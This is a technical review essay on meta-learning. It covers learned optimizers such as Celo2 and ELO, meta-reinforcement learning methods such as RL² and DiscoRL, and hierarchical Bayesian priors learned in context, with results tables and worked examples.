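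Tuning mattered because the best step size for Celo2 fell 23-fold, from 0.000464 on a language model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 on the one with 1.3 billion. An optimizer that had learned one fixed step size on small networks would have taken steps far too large for the 1.3-billion-weight model.

The comparison with Muon shows most clearly what the learned part contributes. On a language model with 124 million weights, Moudgil and colleagues gave Celo2 the same scale factor as Muon. The two optimizers then differed only in what they orthogonalized, which was a fading average of gradients in Muon and the small network's output in Celo2. The final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Without Muon's scale factor, Celo2 reached 3.368. In this test, a rule learned from four tiny image tasks did about as well as a well-chosen average.

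### Built-in constraints or more tasks?

Normalizing a learned optimizer's output prevents it from inheriting a step size from its training tasks. Meta-training can no longer fix the length of the step, so the user has to supply it. In the earlier toy problem with a single weight, the output was not normalized, and the learned step size failed on a steeper loss.

This constraint also limits the optimizer. With only one weight, $u/\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is always $1$ or $-1$, so apart from weight decay every step has length $\eta$, even close to the solution. The optimizer can settle only because the user's schedule shrinks $\eta$.

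Moudgil and colleagues changed design choices one at a time to see which mattered, testing each change on the language model with 30 million weights. They used a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization or Adam.

| Version of the optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Second output to scale each weight's change | 3.900 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
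| No task augmentation | 4.417 |

Normalization helped only when it was used during meta-training. Adding it afterwards made the result slightly worse (3.992). Much of its benefit therefore comes from changing what the small network learns.

Task augmentation helped four times as much. It rescales the target network's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimizer has to work at very different scales. The largest gain in this table therefore came from more varied training tasks, but the designers specifically varied scale because they expected it to change. Adding a thousand image datasets at the same scale might not have had the same effect.

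These tests also qualify the claim that language modelling was entirely new to Celo2. Its meta-training included no text, but the researchers used a language model to compare different sizes for its network and other settings, so in a sense they acted as a further outer loop.

Older work gives partial support to both sides. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022) analysed when an optimizer remains stable on a noisy quadratic loss like the one above, in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*. They used the results to modify a learned optimizer, which then worked on tasks far from its meta-training. With the same compute per step, it beat the best earlier learned optimizer. But VeLO later outperformed a version of this design meta-trained on only one task.

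*Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) introduced Celo, the predecessor of Celo2. Celo also needed little meta-training, but according to the later Celo2 paper, it failed on large tasks because it learned its own step-size schedule.

VeLO and Celo2 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate the effect of their constraints from the effect of their training tasks. They use different networks, training tasks, unroll lengths and objectives. Only one includes orthogonalization, and only one had its step size tuned for each test. A fair comparison would train both designs on both sets of tasks and allow the same tuning for both, but neither paper does this.

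The evidence shows that a few suitable constraints can help learned optimizers generalize surprisingly well from a small meta-training set, though even with those constraints, more tasks could still help substantially.

### Learning from longer runs

Short unrolls remain a weakness of low-compute meta-training. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue that such training is inefficient because it constantly restarts from random weights. The optimizer soon learns to handle the early steps, but most of the meta-training compute still goes to them.

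The ELO method saves the state of a training run at the point where the loss was lowest, just before progress stopped or the run went wrong. The next unroll resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8, so a chain of short unrolls can reach very late steps. Raising this probability from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the latest step reached from about 5,000 to 91,000.

Frequent resuming, used on its own, made meta-training unstable because an untrained optimizer's errors build up over a long run. Huang and colleagues therefore start by training the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, either AdamW or Muon. They score the direction of each update separately from its size and gradually replace imitation with the ordinary loss on the task. The whole process takes less than seven GPU-hours on the same four image tasks as Celo2.

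ELO was applied to Celo2 and to an older learned optimizer that does not normalize its output. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of two kinds of network after 50,000 steps.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| Older learned optimizer | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Older learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
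| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

The older design gained 43 percentage points on the vision transformer with the same architecture and the same four basic tasks, so its failure was largely due to how it was trained. This weakens the case that built-in constraints are essential, but it doesn't show that the optimizer learned everything from the tasks. Imitation alone brought a large improvement, and resuming added more. A hand-designed optimizer's assumptions can thus enter a learned one through imitation as well as through its architecture. AdamW was the best optimizer to imitate for the older design, and Muon was the best for Celo2.

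Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, it still improved on ordinary Celo2, but Muon performed best. Huang and colleagues chose the resume probability partly by its results on the 124-million-weight model, so the result at that size is not a fully independent test. They acknowledge that their optimizers carry over less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, but still believe large-scale meta-training is crucial for broader generalization.

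### Recombining past gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, restrict the optimizer in another way. Theirs stores averages $S_h$ of the gradient over separate stretches of the past, with each stretch twice as long as the one after it. For each group of up to 256 weights, a small network predicts a coefficient $\alpha_h$ for every stretch, and the update is

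$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h.$$

Every update is thus a blend of past gradients. The network learns only the proportions and the overall size, so unlike Celo2, it sets its own step size.

Meta-training one learned optimizer took 0.87 GPU-hours, in runs of 160 steps on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. The optimizer then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps and reached a final validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam. The gap was smaller on GPT-Tiny, another small language model, at 4.25 against Adam's 4.27. The learned optimizer had the highest accuracy in seven of nine tests on graph networks, which process data about connected items. On a vision transformer, gradient descent with momentum had 32.5 per cent accuracy at the point of lowest validation loss, against 31.1 per cent for the learned optimizer.

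These wins are weaker evidence than Celo2's because the competing optimizers ran with default settings. Adam also trained the embeddings and output layer of both language models in the main results. The learned optimizer used a much longer record of past gradients in the tests than in meta-training, so the coefficients it had learned for short histories carried over to much longer ones. The BERT-Tiny result depended on the longer record, since with the original 63 steps the loss was 3.82, slightly worse than Adam's. The longer record also takes much more memory, 301 megabytes for BERT-Tiny compared with Adam's 35.

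Still, a learned step size can work on runs hundreds of times longer than those in meta-training, at least for small networks. Having the user set the step size is one way to make an optimizer generalize, but it may not be the only one.

### Does the optimizer change what a network learns?

Most of these tests measure how quickly the loss falls and how low it gets. But two optimizers could reach the same loss and produce networks that behave differently on new data.

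There is good evidence that the choice among hand-designed optimizers affects what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently, starting every optimizer from the same weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, which takes account of how changes to different weights interact, forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent. The Shampoo networks' internal features also varied in fewer independent directions. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the choice of optimizer therefore limits which solutions a network can reach, as the architecture does.

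*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates a network using small random batches of data. Networks trained with SGD tended to rely on simpler features, while those trained with Adam used a richer set and did better on six benchmarks whose training data contained a misleading shortcut. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) likewise describes the optimizer as an implicit prior over solutions.

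Learned optimizers should be able to have such preferences too, and their meta-training may do little to control them. VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final training loss, so two versions that reached the same loss through very different solutions would have had the same score, even if one solution worked far better on new data. Scoring an optimizer on held-out data, as Choi and colleagues did, rewards solutions that generalize, but only to data like that in the meta-training tasks.

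Direct evidence is limited. Metz and Maheswaranathan (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained an optimizer on thousands of tasks and gave it the validation loss as an input. They report that its updates had a regularizing effect, meaning the updates favoured some solutions over others in ways the loss did not specify.

Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers overfitted on ImageNet with the amount of image distortion that suited AdamW. The learned optimizers did best with stronger distortion, which made AdamW's results worse. They may reach solutions that depend more on details of the training images, but they may also just fit the images faster.

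Choi and colleagues trained a graph network with their optimizer for 32 steps, then continued training one copy with it and another with Adam. After 500 steps, the training loss was 0.25 with their optimizer and 0.30 with Adam. They say the two copies reached different solutions, but the difference in loss could mean only that one had made more progress.

For a convincing test, researchers could follow the example of Pascanu and colleagues and train copies of one network from the same starting weights, some with AdamW and others with a learned optimizer, until they reached the same loss. The researchers could then compare which features the copies use, how much they forget when they learn something new, and how they behave on unfamiliar data.

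## What do learned reinforcement learning methods inherit from their training environments?

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data by acting, unlike a learned optimizer, which works on data that someone else has collected. A learned reinforcement learning method therefore also inherits biases about which actions to try. These biases can determine whether the agent ever encounters the evidence that would correct its other biases.

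Researchers use the term meta-reinforcement learning for two different things. In one, the agent itself adapts, as in RL², the recurrent agent of Duan and colleagues, which learns about each new task in its memory while its weights stay frozen. In the other, meta-training produces an update rule that trains new agents from random weights. An agent that adapts through memory may need only a few attempts at a task, whereas a learned rule may need millions of steps to train each new agent.

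### Exploration that paid off in training

Hoppmann and Scholz explain that the need to explore is implicit in RL²'s objective, which is the total reward over several attempts at the same task. Trying something new is worthwhile only if the agent can later use what it finds.

Meta-training can produce good exploration. Mikulik and colleagues found near-optimal behaviour with two levers, and Duan and colleagues tried up to 50. With five levers and ten pulls, Duan's agent collected 6.7 rewards on average, as many as the best hand-designed method. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it collected 439, against 464 for an approximation of the Bayes-optimal strategy. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the approximation's choices, it performed as well as the approximation, so the network could represent better exploration than it had learned through meta-training.

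The length of the training tasks matters too. In another experiment, the agent had two attempts at finding a target in each training maze. On new mazes of the same size, its successful routes averaged 52 steps at the first attempt and 39 at the second. When the researchers allowed five attempts, the last three took 43 to 44 steps, so the agent stopped improving after the second attempt, where its training tasks had ended.

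An agent can miss a valuable option if that option never paid off in training. Suppose a task has three levers, A, B and C, and lasts 100 pulls. In every training task, either A or B pays 1 on each pull, with equal probability, and the other two levers pay nothing. One optimal policy is to pull A first, stay with it if it pays and otherwise switch to B for good. If an agent that has learned this policy meets a new task in which A pays 1 and C pays 10, it pulls A, gets a reward and never tries C, so it collects 100 when it could have collected almost 1,000.

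Including C in the training tasks helps only if it pays often enough. Suppose C pays 10 in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training tasks, and each task lasts $N$ pulls. An agent that begins with C earns $10N$ if C pays. If C doesn't pay, the agent has wasted a pull and earns $N - 1.5$ on average. An agent that never tries C earns $N - 0.5$. Beginning with C is therefore better only if

$$10N\varepsilon + (N - 1.5)(1 - \varepsilon) > N - 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{9N + 1.5}.$$

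With 100 pulls, the ideal agent for these training tasks tries C only if C yields a reward in more than about one task in 900. With ten pulls, the threshold is about one in 90. If C yields a reward in only one task in 2,000, the agent never tries it, even though its prior gives that possibility a nonzero probability.

More experience with A doesn't help, because it provides no information about C. The coin forecasters saw every toss regardless of what they believed, so their soft leanings faded. But when an agent's beliefs determine which data it collects, a soft leaning can have the same effect as a hard limit.

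### Exploration that meta-training fails to find

The agent in the lever example does what is best for its training tasks, but real agents sometimes explore much less than is best for theirs. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trained RL² on tasks where one lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The other levers' rewards averaged zero across tasks, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, exploring first and then staying with the best lever would have earned a high total reward. But in four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the safe lever and collected exactly 50. When the safe lever gave no reward, RL² learned to explore and did well.

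Norman and Clune trace the failure to explore to the early stages of meta-training. A network with random weights can't yet use a good lever when it finds one, so exploring lowers its total reward and it learns to stop. It then gets no practice at using discoveries, so exploring never starts to increase its reward.

Their remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies. One tries to maximize reward in a single attempt. The other explores, and earns reward when its discoveries help the first policy do better. After training, the researchers choose how many exploratory attempts to make before switching to the first policy. First-Explore collected a reward of 127.7 on the lever tasks. In mazes where most goals carried a penalty, it averaged 0.47, against an upper bound of 0.64. RL² learned to turn on the spot in these mazes and scored zero in every run.

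One drawback of separating the policies is that the exploring policy isn't trained to avoid penalties. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that might try dangerous actions in a real kitchen. The method also wouldn't have found lever C if C had never given a reward in training, because trying it would never have helped the other policy.

### Correcting a wrong prior about where to look

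Letting the weights change again is one way to correct inherited exploration. In *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) meta-trained agents to find a hidden goal that was always in the same quarter of a circle's edge, then moved the goals to a different quarter. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 1 is an agent trained from scratch on the new task.

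On the new task, RL² with frozen weights scored −0.49, worse than an untrained agent. Further training of its weights on that task raised the score to 0.52. MAML, which always updates its weights, scored 0.80. The reward in these experiments depended on the distance to the goal, so every movement gave the agent some information.

The result changed when the agent received a reward only near the goal. MAML then scored 0.00, because it searched only where the training goals had been and found no reward to learn from. RL² with continued training scored 0.42. MAML's bias is soft when the data can contradict it, as in the earlier toy example with a single weight, but here the same kind of bias kept the agent from collecting such data.

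Another approach is to keep the prior explicit and make sure it isn't too confident, as *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) does with Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent repeatedly draws one possibility at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. If C gives a reward in one training task in 2,000, the agent would try C about once in 2,000 pulls, so it would eventually find out whether C gives a reward, unless its prior gave C a weight of zero.

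Zhou and colleagues assume that each task has a list of numbers that determines how much future reward each action brings, and that these lists come from one normal distribution. Their method estimates the distribution's mean and spread from earlier tasks. With few tasks, the estimated spread may be too small, which would make the agent stop exploring too soon, so they widen it. In simulations of a recommendation system, the method soon performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true distribution, even when some of its assumptions were wrong.

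Learning the spread takes many more tasks than learning the mean. According to their bounds, a learned mean starts to help after a number of tasks proportional to $H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode (one attempt at a task). Learning the spread too raises this to a number proportional to $N^2H^2$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per task. With 50 episodes per task, that is 2,500 times as many tasks, ignoring constants. Widening guards only against errors from having seen too few tasks, and offers no guarantee for a new task from a different distribution.

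### Rules that train new agents

The second kind of meta-reinforcement learning grew out of Learned Policy Gradient, which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2020. An agent trained with it outputs a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The update rule is an LSTM that processes a stretch of the agent's experience backwards and outputs a target for the 30 numbers and an adjustment to the policy. Meta-training changes the rule so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

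The meta-training set consisted of 15 toy environments. Most were small grids with objects to collect, and the others were chains in which the first action determined a reward that came only at the end. Meta-training on these environments led the rule to encode information about future rewards in the 30 numbers, much like the value estimates in hand-designed methods. Agents then trained with the rule on Atari games, which are far more complex, did better than humans on 14 of them.

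Adding the chains with delayed rewards to the toy training environments considerably improved the rule's results on Atari, as did increasing the number of environments. The rule beat A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of the training environments but did worse than A2C on Atari as a whole. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule specialises in certain kinds of problem. They also had to choose settings such as the step size by hand for new environments.

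DiscoRL applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its update rule is a meta-network that sets the targets for an agent's policy and predictions, and that starts with random weights (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Many agents share this meta-network while training in parallel, each in its own environment. The researchers measure how well the agents perform and calculate a *meta-gradient*, which shows how to change the meta-network to improve that performance. The resulting predictions contain information about events such as large upcoming rewards, and about how random the agent's future actions will be.

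The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections of environments it had not seen, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The researchers then added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 learned from more environments and more kinds of environment, so comparing it with Disco57 cannot separate the effects of number and variety.

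### What the training games leave out

Even training on 103 environments did not give DiscoRL unusually good exploration. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested Disco103 on DeepSea, a puzzle where the agent reaches the reward only after a long series of correct moves. At a depth of 12, Disco103 solved the puzzle in 12 of 15 runs, while the hand-designed methods A2C and DQN each solved it in 11. None of the three solved the deeper versions reliably. One possible reason is that the rule does not receive the agent's observations, so it cannot directly detect whether the agent has reached somewhere new.

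*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a smaller experiment, shows more clearly how the training games limit a rule. It followed DiscoRL's procedure but used 16 artificial games in which random neural networks determined events and rewards. Each game had four actions, lasted 128 steps and gave a reward or penalty at every step. Agents trained with the resulting rule closed an average of 88 to 98 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of training games. On four games from the same generator that were not used in training, they closed 96 per cent.

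Gaspard then trained agents on six games designed by people. The table gives their average scores after 4 million steps, where higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Q*bert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
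| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on every game, so it had learned something general from random games. But it never matched DQN. In Acrobot, the agent must build momentum for some time before it can reach the goal. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents still failed almost every time, while DQN was already close to its final score. Games with constant rewards and short episodes had given the rule little training on long delays. This is consistent with how Learned Policy Gradient benefited from the delayed chains.

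The evidence comes from only one meta-training run of about 225 million steps, whereas the best version of Disco57 used roughly 34 billion. Gaspard notes that more meta-training might close some of the gap.

Disco103 scored barely higher than the untrained rule on Breakout, even though the game was in its meta-training set. DiscoRL's own agents were large networks that learned from images over much longer training runs, whereas Gaspard's were small and read the console's memory. A learned rule may therefore depend on the agents and training length used in meta-training, as well as on the games. The mismatch does not always hurt performance, since Disco103 beat DQN on Q*bert and Seaquest under the same conditions.

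### Rules proposed by language models

A language model can also write an update rule as computer code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several other methods. One trained a neural network as the rule, as in most of the work above. Others trained a second network to copy the first, or searched for a short formula that gave similar outputs. The language model started from a hand-written algorithm and proposed new ones, given the results of its earlier proposals. The researchers kept the proposal that did best on the training tasks.

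In one test, the rule to be learned was the part of PPO, a popular hand-designed method, that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The language model's proposals did worst on the training tasks and best on new ones, and were very similar to the PPO formula from which the search had started. In another test, the search started from Adam, and the best proposal was almost the same as Adam. That proposal did better in new environments than a learned optimizer that had overfitted its training tasks, though it had the advantage of a step size tuned for each environment.

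These rules thus inherit most of their assumptions from people, through the starting algorithm and the published research in the language model's training text. The training environments matter less, because they only help to choose among a few dozen proposals. Inheriting assumptions from people probably explains the good results on new tasks, since researchers have already tested PPO and Adam on a wide variety of problems. It also makes the search less likely to find something researchers have overlooked.

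The language-model approach failed badly when the rule had many unusual inputs, such as the inactivity of the unit each weight feeds into. Goldie and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, and much stronger models now exist, so this result may be out of date. They left language models out of their test of Learned Policy Gradient because they had no suitable hand-written algorithm to start from. In that test, copying the learned rule into a second network improved its average results on new games. They ran meta-training only once for each rule, so the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

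### Reward as an unquestioned input

All these methods take the reward as given. RL² receives it as an input, and so do Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL's meta-network. The outer loop then uses the same reward to score the result. In Learned Policy Gradient, for example, the rule reads each reward $r_t$, and meta-training maximises the expected value of

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. The language models' proposals compete on reward too. Even the evolved losses of Houthooft and colleagues, which mostly do without reward as an input, survived because they led to high reward.

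Meta-training of this kind can teach an agent to disregard a single lucky reward, because luck doesn't last and relying on it lowers $G$, but it cannot teach an agent that a steady reward is for the wrong thing. Suppose one lever does a useful job and gives a reward of 1, while another does nothing useful but gives 10 because of a faulty counter. The outer loop counts the 10 like any other reward, so it favours agents that find the faulty lever and keep pulling it.

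In Luo's tests, Disco103 followed the reward closely. When Luo reversed the sign of the reward partway through training, the agents relearned the task and reached nearly perfect scores under the new reward. A2C did equally well, so this ability is not specific to learned rules. In a simple game of catching a falling object, Disco103 also learned well when Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. This depended partly on a memory that the rule keeps throughout an agent's training. When Luo erased the memory after each update, the rule no longer worked well with rewards below their normal size.

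This flexibility is useful in a game with a correct score, but if someone reversed the reward by mistake, the agent would learn the reversed task just as thoroughly.

Restricting a rule's inputs can make inherited biases less likely, but it also limits what the rule can learn. Oh and colleagues point out that Learned Policy Gradient receives no environment-specific information except the reward. This makes it hard for the rule to pick up biases from its training environments, though they warn that it still might. The restriction also prevents the rule from learning to discount the reward when the counter that produces it is visibly broken.

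A rule can learn when to doubt the reward only if the outer loop scores agents on something other than the reward they receive in the inner loop. In a simulated task, designers could reward the agent using a faulty counter of useful work but score it on the work it actually did. This requires a better measure than the reward, at least during meta-training. Such a measure is hard to find when the reward stands in for what people want, as in learning from human feedback.

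## Can a learner be trained to revise its own prior?

Meta-training usually sets a learner's prior once. The coin forecaster with a Beta(10,10) prior favours fairness equally for every new coin, even if the last hundred coins each came up heads nine times in ten. A person would soon expect the next coin to be biased too. Hierarchical Bayesian inference is the standard way to carry such experience from one task to the next, and researchers have trained networks that approximate it.

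### Learning a prior from earlier tasks

In hierarchical Bayesian inference, several tasks share a prior that the learner does not know. A hyperprior gives a weight to each prior that the tasks might share. Let $\pi$ stand for one of these candidates, and $D_1, \dots, D_K$ for the data from $K$ earlier tasks. The learner first uses Bayes' rule to update the weights of the candidates:

$$p(\pi \mid D_{1:K}) \propto p(\pi) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(D_k \mid \pi).$$

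It then averages the candidates to get a prior for the next task $T$:

$$p(T \mid D_{1:K}) = \sum_\pi p(T \mid \pi)\, p(\pi \mid D_{1:K}).$$

Suppose that each task has a hidden value to estimate. These values follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around a common centre $\mu$, and each observation is the task's value plus noise with variance 1. After $n$ observations with average $\bar{x}$, the best estimate is

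$$\frac{\mu + n\bar{x}}{1 + n},$$

so the centre of the prior counts as much as one observation. If two observations average 6, a learner with a fixed prior centred on 0 estimates $12/3 = 4$.

Suppose the values in many earlier tasks clustered around 6. A learner with a wide hyperprior moves the centre of its prior to about 6 and estimates 6. If the hyperprior allows only centres between −3 and 3, the centre stops near 3 and the estimate is about 5. If all the allowed centres start out equally likely and the known values from 20 earlier tasks average 6, this restricted learner's posterior mean for the centre is 2.98. More such tasks bring it closer to 3 but never past it.

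More data from the new task can still correct the estimate. The table assumes that the observations keep averaging 6.

| Observations from the new task | Prior centred on 0 | Prior stopped at 3 | Prior moved to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 5.73 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 5.94 | 5.97 | 6.00 |

The prior's centre cannot move past 3, but observations can still pull the estimate towards 6, because a normal distribution centred on 3 gives some weight to values near 6. A hyperprior that also covered the spread would reduce the error further. With the centre stuck at 3, a variance of 10 fits the earlier values best, and a prior that wide gives an estimate of about 5.9 after two observations.

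A learner can't revise its prior to include the right answer if every candidate prior excludes it. Suppose a thermostat's manufacturer isn't sure how many households want 20 degrees and how many want 17, and lets the thermostat learn the proportions from other homes. If every candidate prior gives 12 degrees a weight of zero, so does any average of them. The thermostat then can't learn that a household wants 12 degrees, however many households it observes or however many evenings it spends in one.

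Adding a single candidate changes this. Suppose the hyperprior gives a weight of 0.01 to a candidate under which half of all households want 12 degrees. The probability that the first household wants 12 then starts at 0.005. Once the thermostat learns that this household wants 12, only that candidate remains, and the probability for the next household starts at 0.5.

### What earlier tasks are worth

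Learning a prior helps most when the tasks have a lot in common that the learner does not yet know. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a text that dates from the 1990s, analyses a model in which all tasks share $b$ unknown numbers and each task has another $a$ numbers of its own. In face recognition, the shared numbers could be the weights that extract facial features, and the others could combine those features to recognise one person. If the learner studies $n$ tasks together and sees $m$ examples of each, its total extra log loss per task is roughly

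$$\frac{\log m}{2}\left(a + \frac{b}{n}\right).$$

With $a = 10$ and $b = 1{,}000$, the term in brackets is 1,010 for a single task and 20 for a hundred tasks. For a learner that knew the shared numbers from the start, it would be 10. The result depends on the hyperprior giving some weight to the region around the true prior.

Much of a prior's benefit can come from the hypotheses it rules out. In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, also written in the 1990s, Baxter (2019) argues that the most important feature of a good prior for face recognition is its restricted support. A learner that considers only plausible faces may need just a few pictures of a new person, while one with a vague prior typically needs thousands.

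### MAML as hierarchical Bayes

MAML learns something much like a prior, although its formulas never mention one. In the toy problem with a single weight and loss $(\theta - c)^2$, taking $k$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$ from the starting point $\phi$ gives

$$\theta_k = (1-s)\,c + s\,\phi, \qquad s = (1 - 2\alpha)^k.$$

A Bayesian learner would give the same answer if its prior were centred on the starting weights $\phi$ and counted $s/(1-s)$ times as much as the data. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the prior counts four times as much as the data after one step but only 0.12 times as much after ten, so stopping early makes the prior stronger.

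*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) shows that this correspondence is exact for linear regression with squared error. The implied prior is a normal distribution whose spread depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. For neural networks in general, the correspondence is only approximate. Adding examples weakens the pull of an ordinary prior, but in the toy problem, if the loss is an average over examples, as in MAML's usual form, only taking more steps weakens the pull towards $\phi$.

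Grant and colleagues describe MAML's meta-training as *empirical Bayes*: it picks the one prior that best fits the training tasks instead of keeping a weighted set of candidates. If later tasks cluster elsewhere, the starting point stays fixed unless someone resumes the outer loop.

### Putting earlier tasks in the context

A network can keep revising its prior after meta-training if its input includes data from earlier tasks. Zhu, Oermann and Cho tested this in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*. Their transformer receives 20 earlier datasets, separated by markers, and then the dataset for the new task, whereas a prior-data fitted network receives only one dataset. Changing the earlier datasets changes the prior without changing the weights.

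To create each training episode, the researchers drew a mean $\mu$ at random between −8 and 8. They drew 21 tasks, each a list of eight numbers from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. Each task had 50 examples, whose targets were the sum of eight random inputs weighted by the task's eight numbers, plus noise. The transformer trained on 10 million such episodes, and the loss included only its predictions for the last task.

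The earlier proof about average log loss applies unchanged if the hidden "task" includes both $\mu$ and the eight numbers. The best possible forecaster therefore uses hierarchical Bayesian inference, although nobody tells the network that a shared centre exists.

Zhu and colleagues compared the network with two Bayesian references. One was given the true centre. The other, the hierarchical reference, inferred the centre from the same 21 datasets that the network received. It was also given the correct form of the model and the range from −8 to 8. Where no exact formula existed, they approximated the Bayesian answer with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow but reliable method that draws many samples from the posterior.

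In linear regression, with centres inside the training range, the network's forecasts nearly matched those of the hierarchical reference. The researchers also tried a version with yes-or-no targets. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by 1,000, between each method's forecasts and those of the reference that knew the true centre, after 20 examples of the new task.

| Method | Centre 0 | Centre 4 | Centre 8 | Centre 10 (outside the range) |
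|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical reference | 2.17 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 5.59 |
| Network with earlier datasets | 5.06 | 1.81 | 1.33 | 3.69 |
| Network without earlier datasets | 12.64 | 14.13 | 37.04 | 62.67 |

The earlier datasets helped most when the centre was far from 0, and less when the new task supplied plenty of its own data. In the original test, where the centre was 0, the network without earlier datasets did much worse after 5 examples than the network with them. It came close to matching that network after 20 examples, with enough computation for the comparison methods to converge.

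A network could also benefit from earlier datasets by mistakenly treating them as extra examples of the new task. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues kept five examples of the new task fixed and varied the earlier datasets. The network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the prior than to those of one who pooled all the data into a single task.

They also trained separate networks with different numbers of earlier datasets, then replaced those datasets with new ones drawn from the same prior. The average divergence between the resulting forecasts was 0.0074 with one earlier dataset and 0.0009 with 30. This drop is expected if the network is estimating a shared prior, since a larger sample of tasks gives a steadier estimate.

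Hierarchical inference can also emerge within a single sequence. In one experiment by Feder and Urbanke, each of 64 symbols had its own probabilities for which symbol came next, but all 64 sets were variations on one distribution, which changed with every sequence. Each symbol was like a separate task with a shared prior. When a symbol first appeared, the transformer had no data on what followed it, but its forecasts were within 0.015 bits of the exact Bayesian ones. Another transformer, trained on sequences with no such distribution to learn, gave all 64 continuations nearly equal probability.

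### Beyond the range of priors seen in training

The most surprising result in the table is that the network was closer to the truth than the hierarchical reference for a centre of 10. In linear regression too, the network did better outside the training range when it was given only a few examples from the new task.

The reference has the same problem as in the example with centres between −3 and 3. Its hyperprior gives no weight to centres above 8, so 20 datasets with a centre of 10 can move its prior only to about 8, and it must correct the remaining error with examples from the new task. The network has no explicit limit at 8, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that it extrapolates to new priors. For instance, it might have learned to average the weights it infers from the earlier datasets and use the result as the centre, which would be nearly ideal within the range and still work beyond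 it.

The training objective doesn't guarantee this. The 20 earlier tasks contain 160 weights in all, so when the true centre is 8, their average typically differs from 8 by about 0.08. An average of 10 would be 25 standard deviations away. As with the coin sequences that almost never occur in training, the loss therefore doesn't determine how the network responds to it. The ideal forecaster for the training episodes would stop near 8, so the network did better by departing from the solution that its training rewards.

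Other tests by Zhu and colleagues showed no such advantage. In one, they warped the normal distribution with a different random matrix in each episode, then moved the centre to 12. The network's divergence from the reference that was given the prior was 0.262, compared with 0.246 for the hierarchical reference, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the network took only 6 milliseconds, while the hierarchical reference took more than four hours.

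In another test, a network trained on a nearly normal prior handled priors with moderately heavy tails, but did badly once the tails were so heavy that the prior had no finite variance. The hierarchical reference failed on almost the same priors. Adding heavy-tailed priors to meta-training solved the problem for both.

### When earlier tasks do harm

More evidence about the prior can make a trained network worse, though it should never make an ideal learner worse on average. Zhu and colleagues trained one network on episodes with up to 10 earlier datasets, then gave it more than 10.

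| Earlier datasets | Hierarchical reference | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0071 | 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
| 15 | 0.0022 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.0022 | 0.032 |

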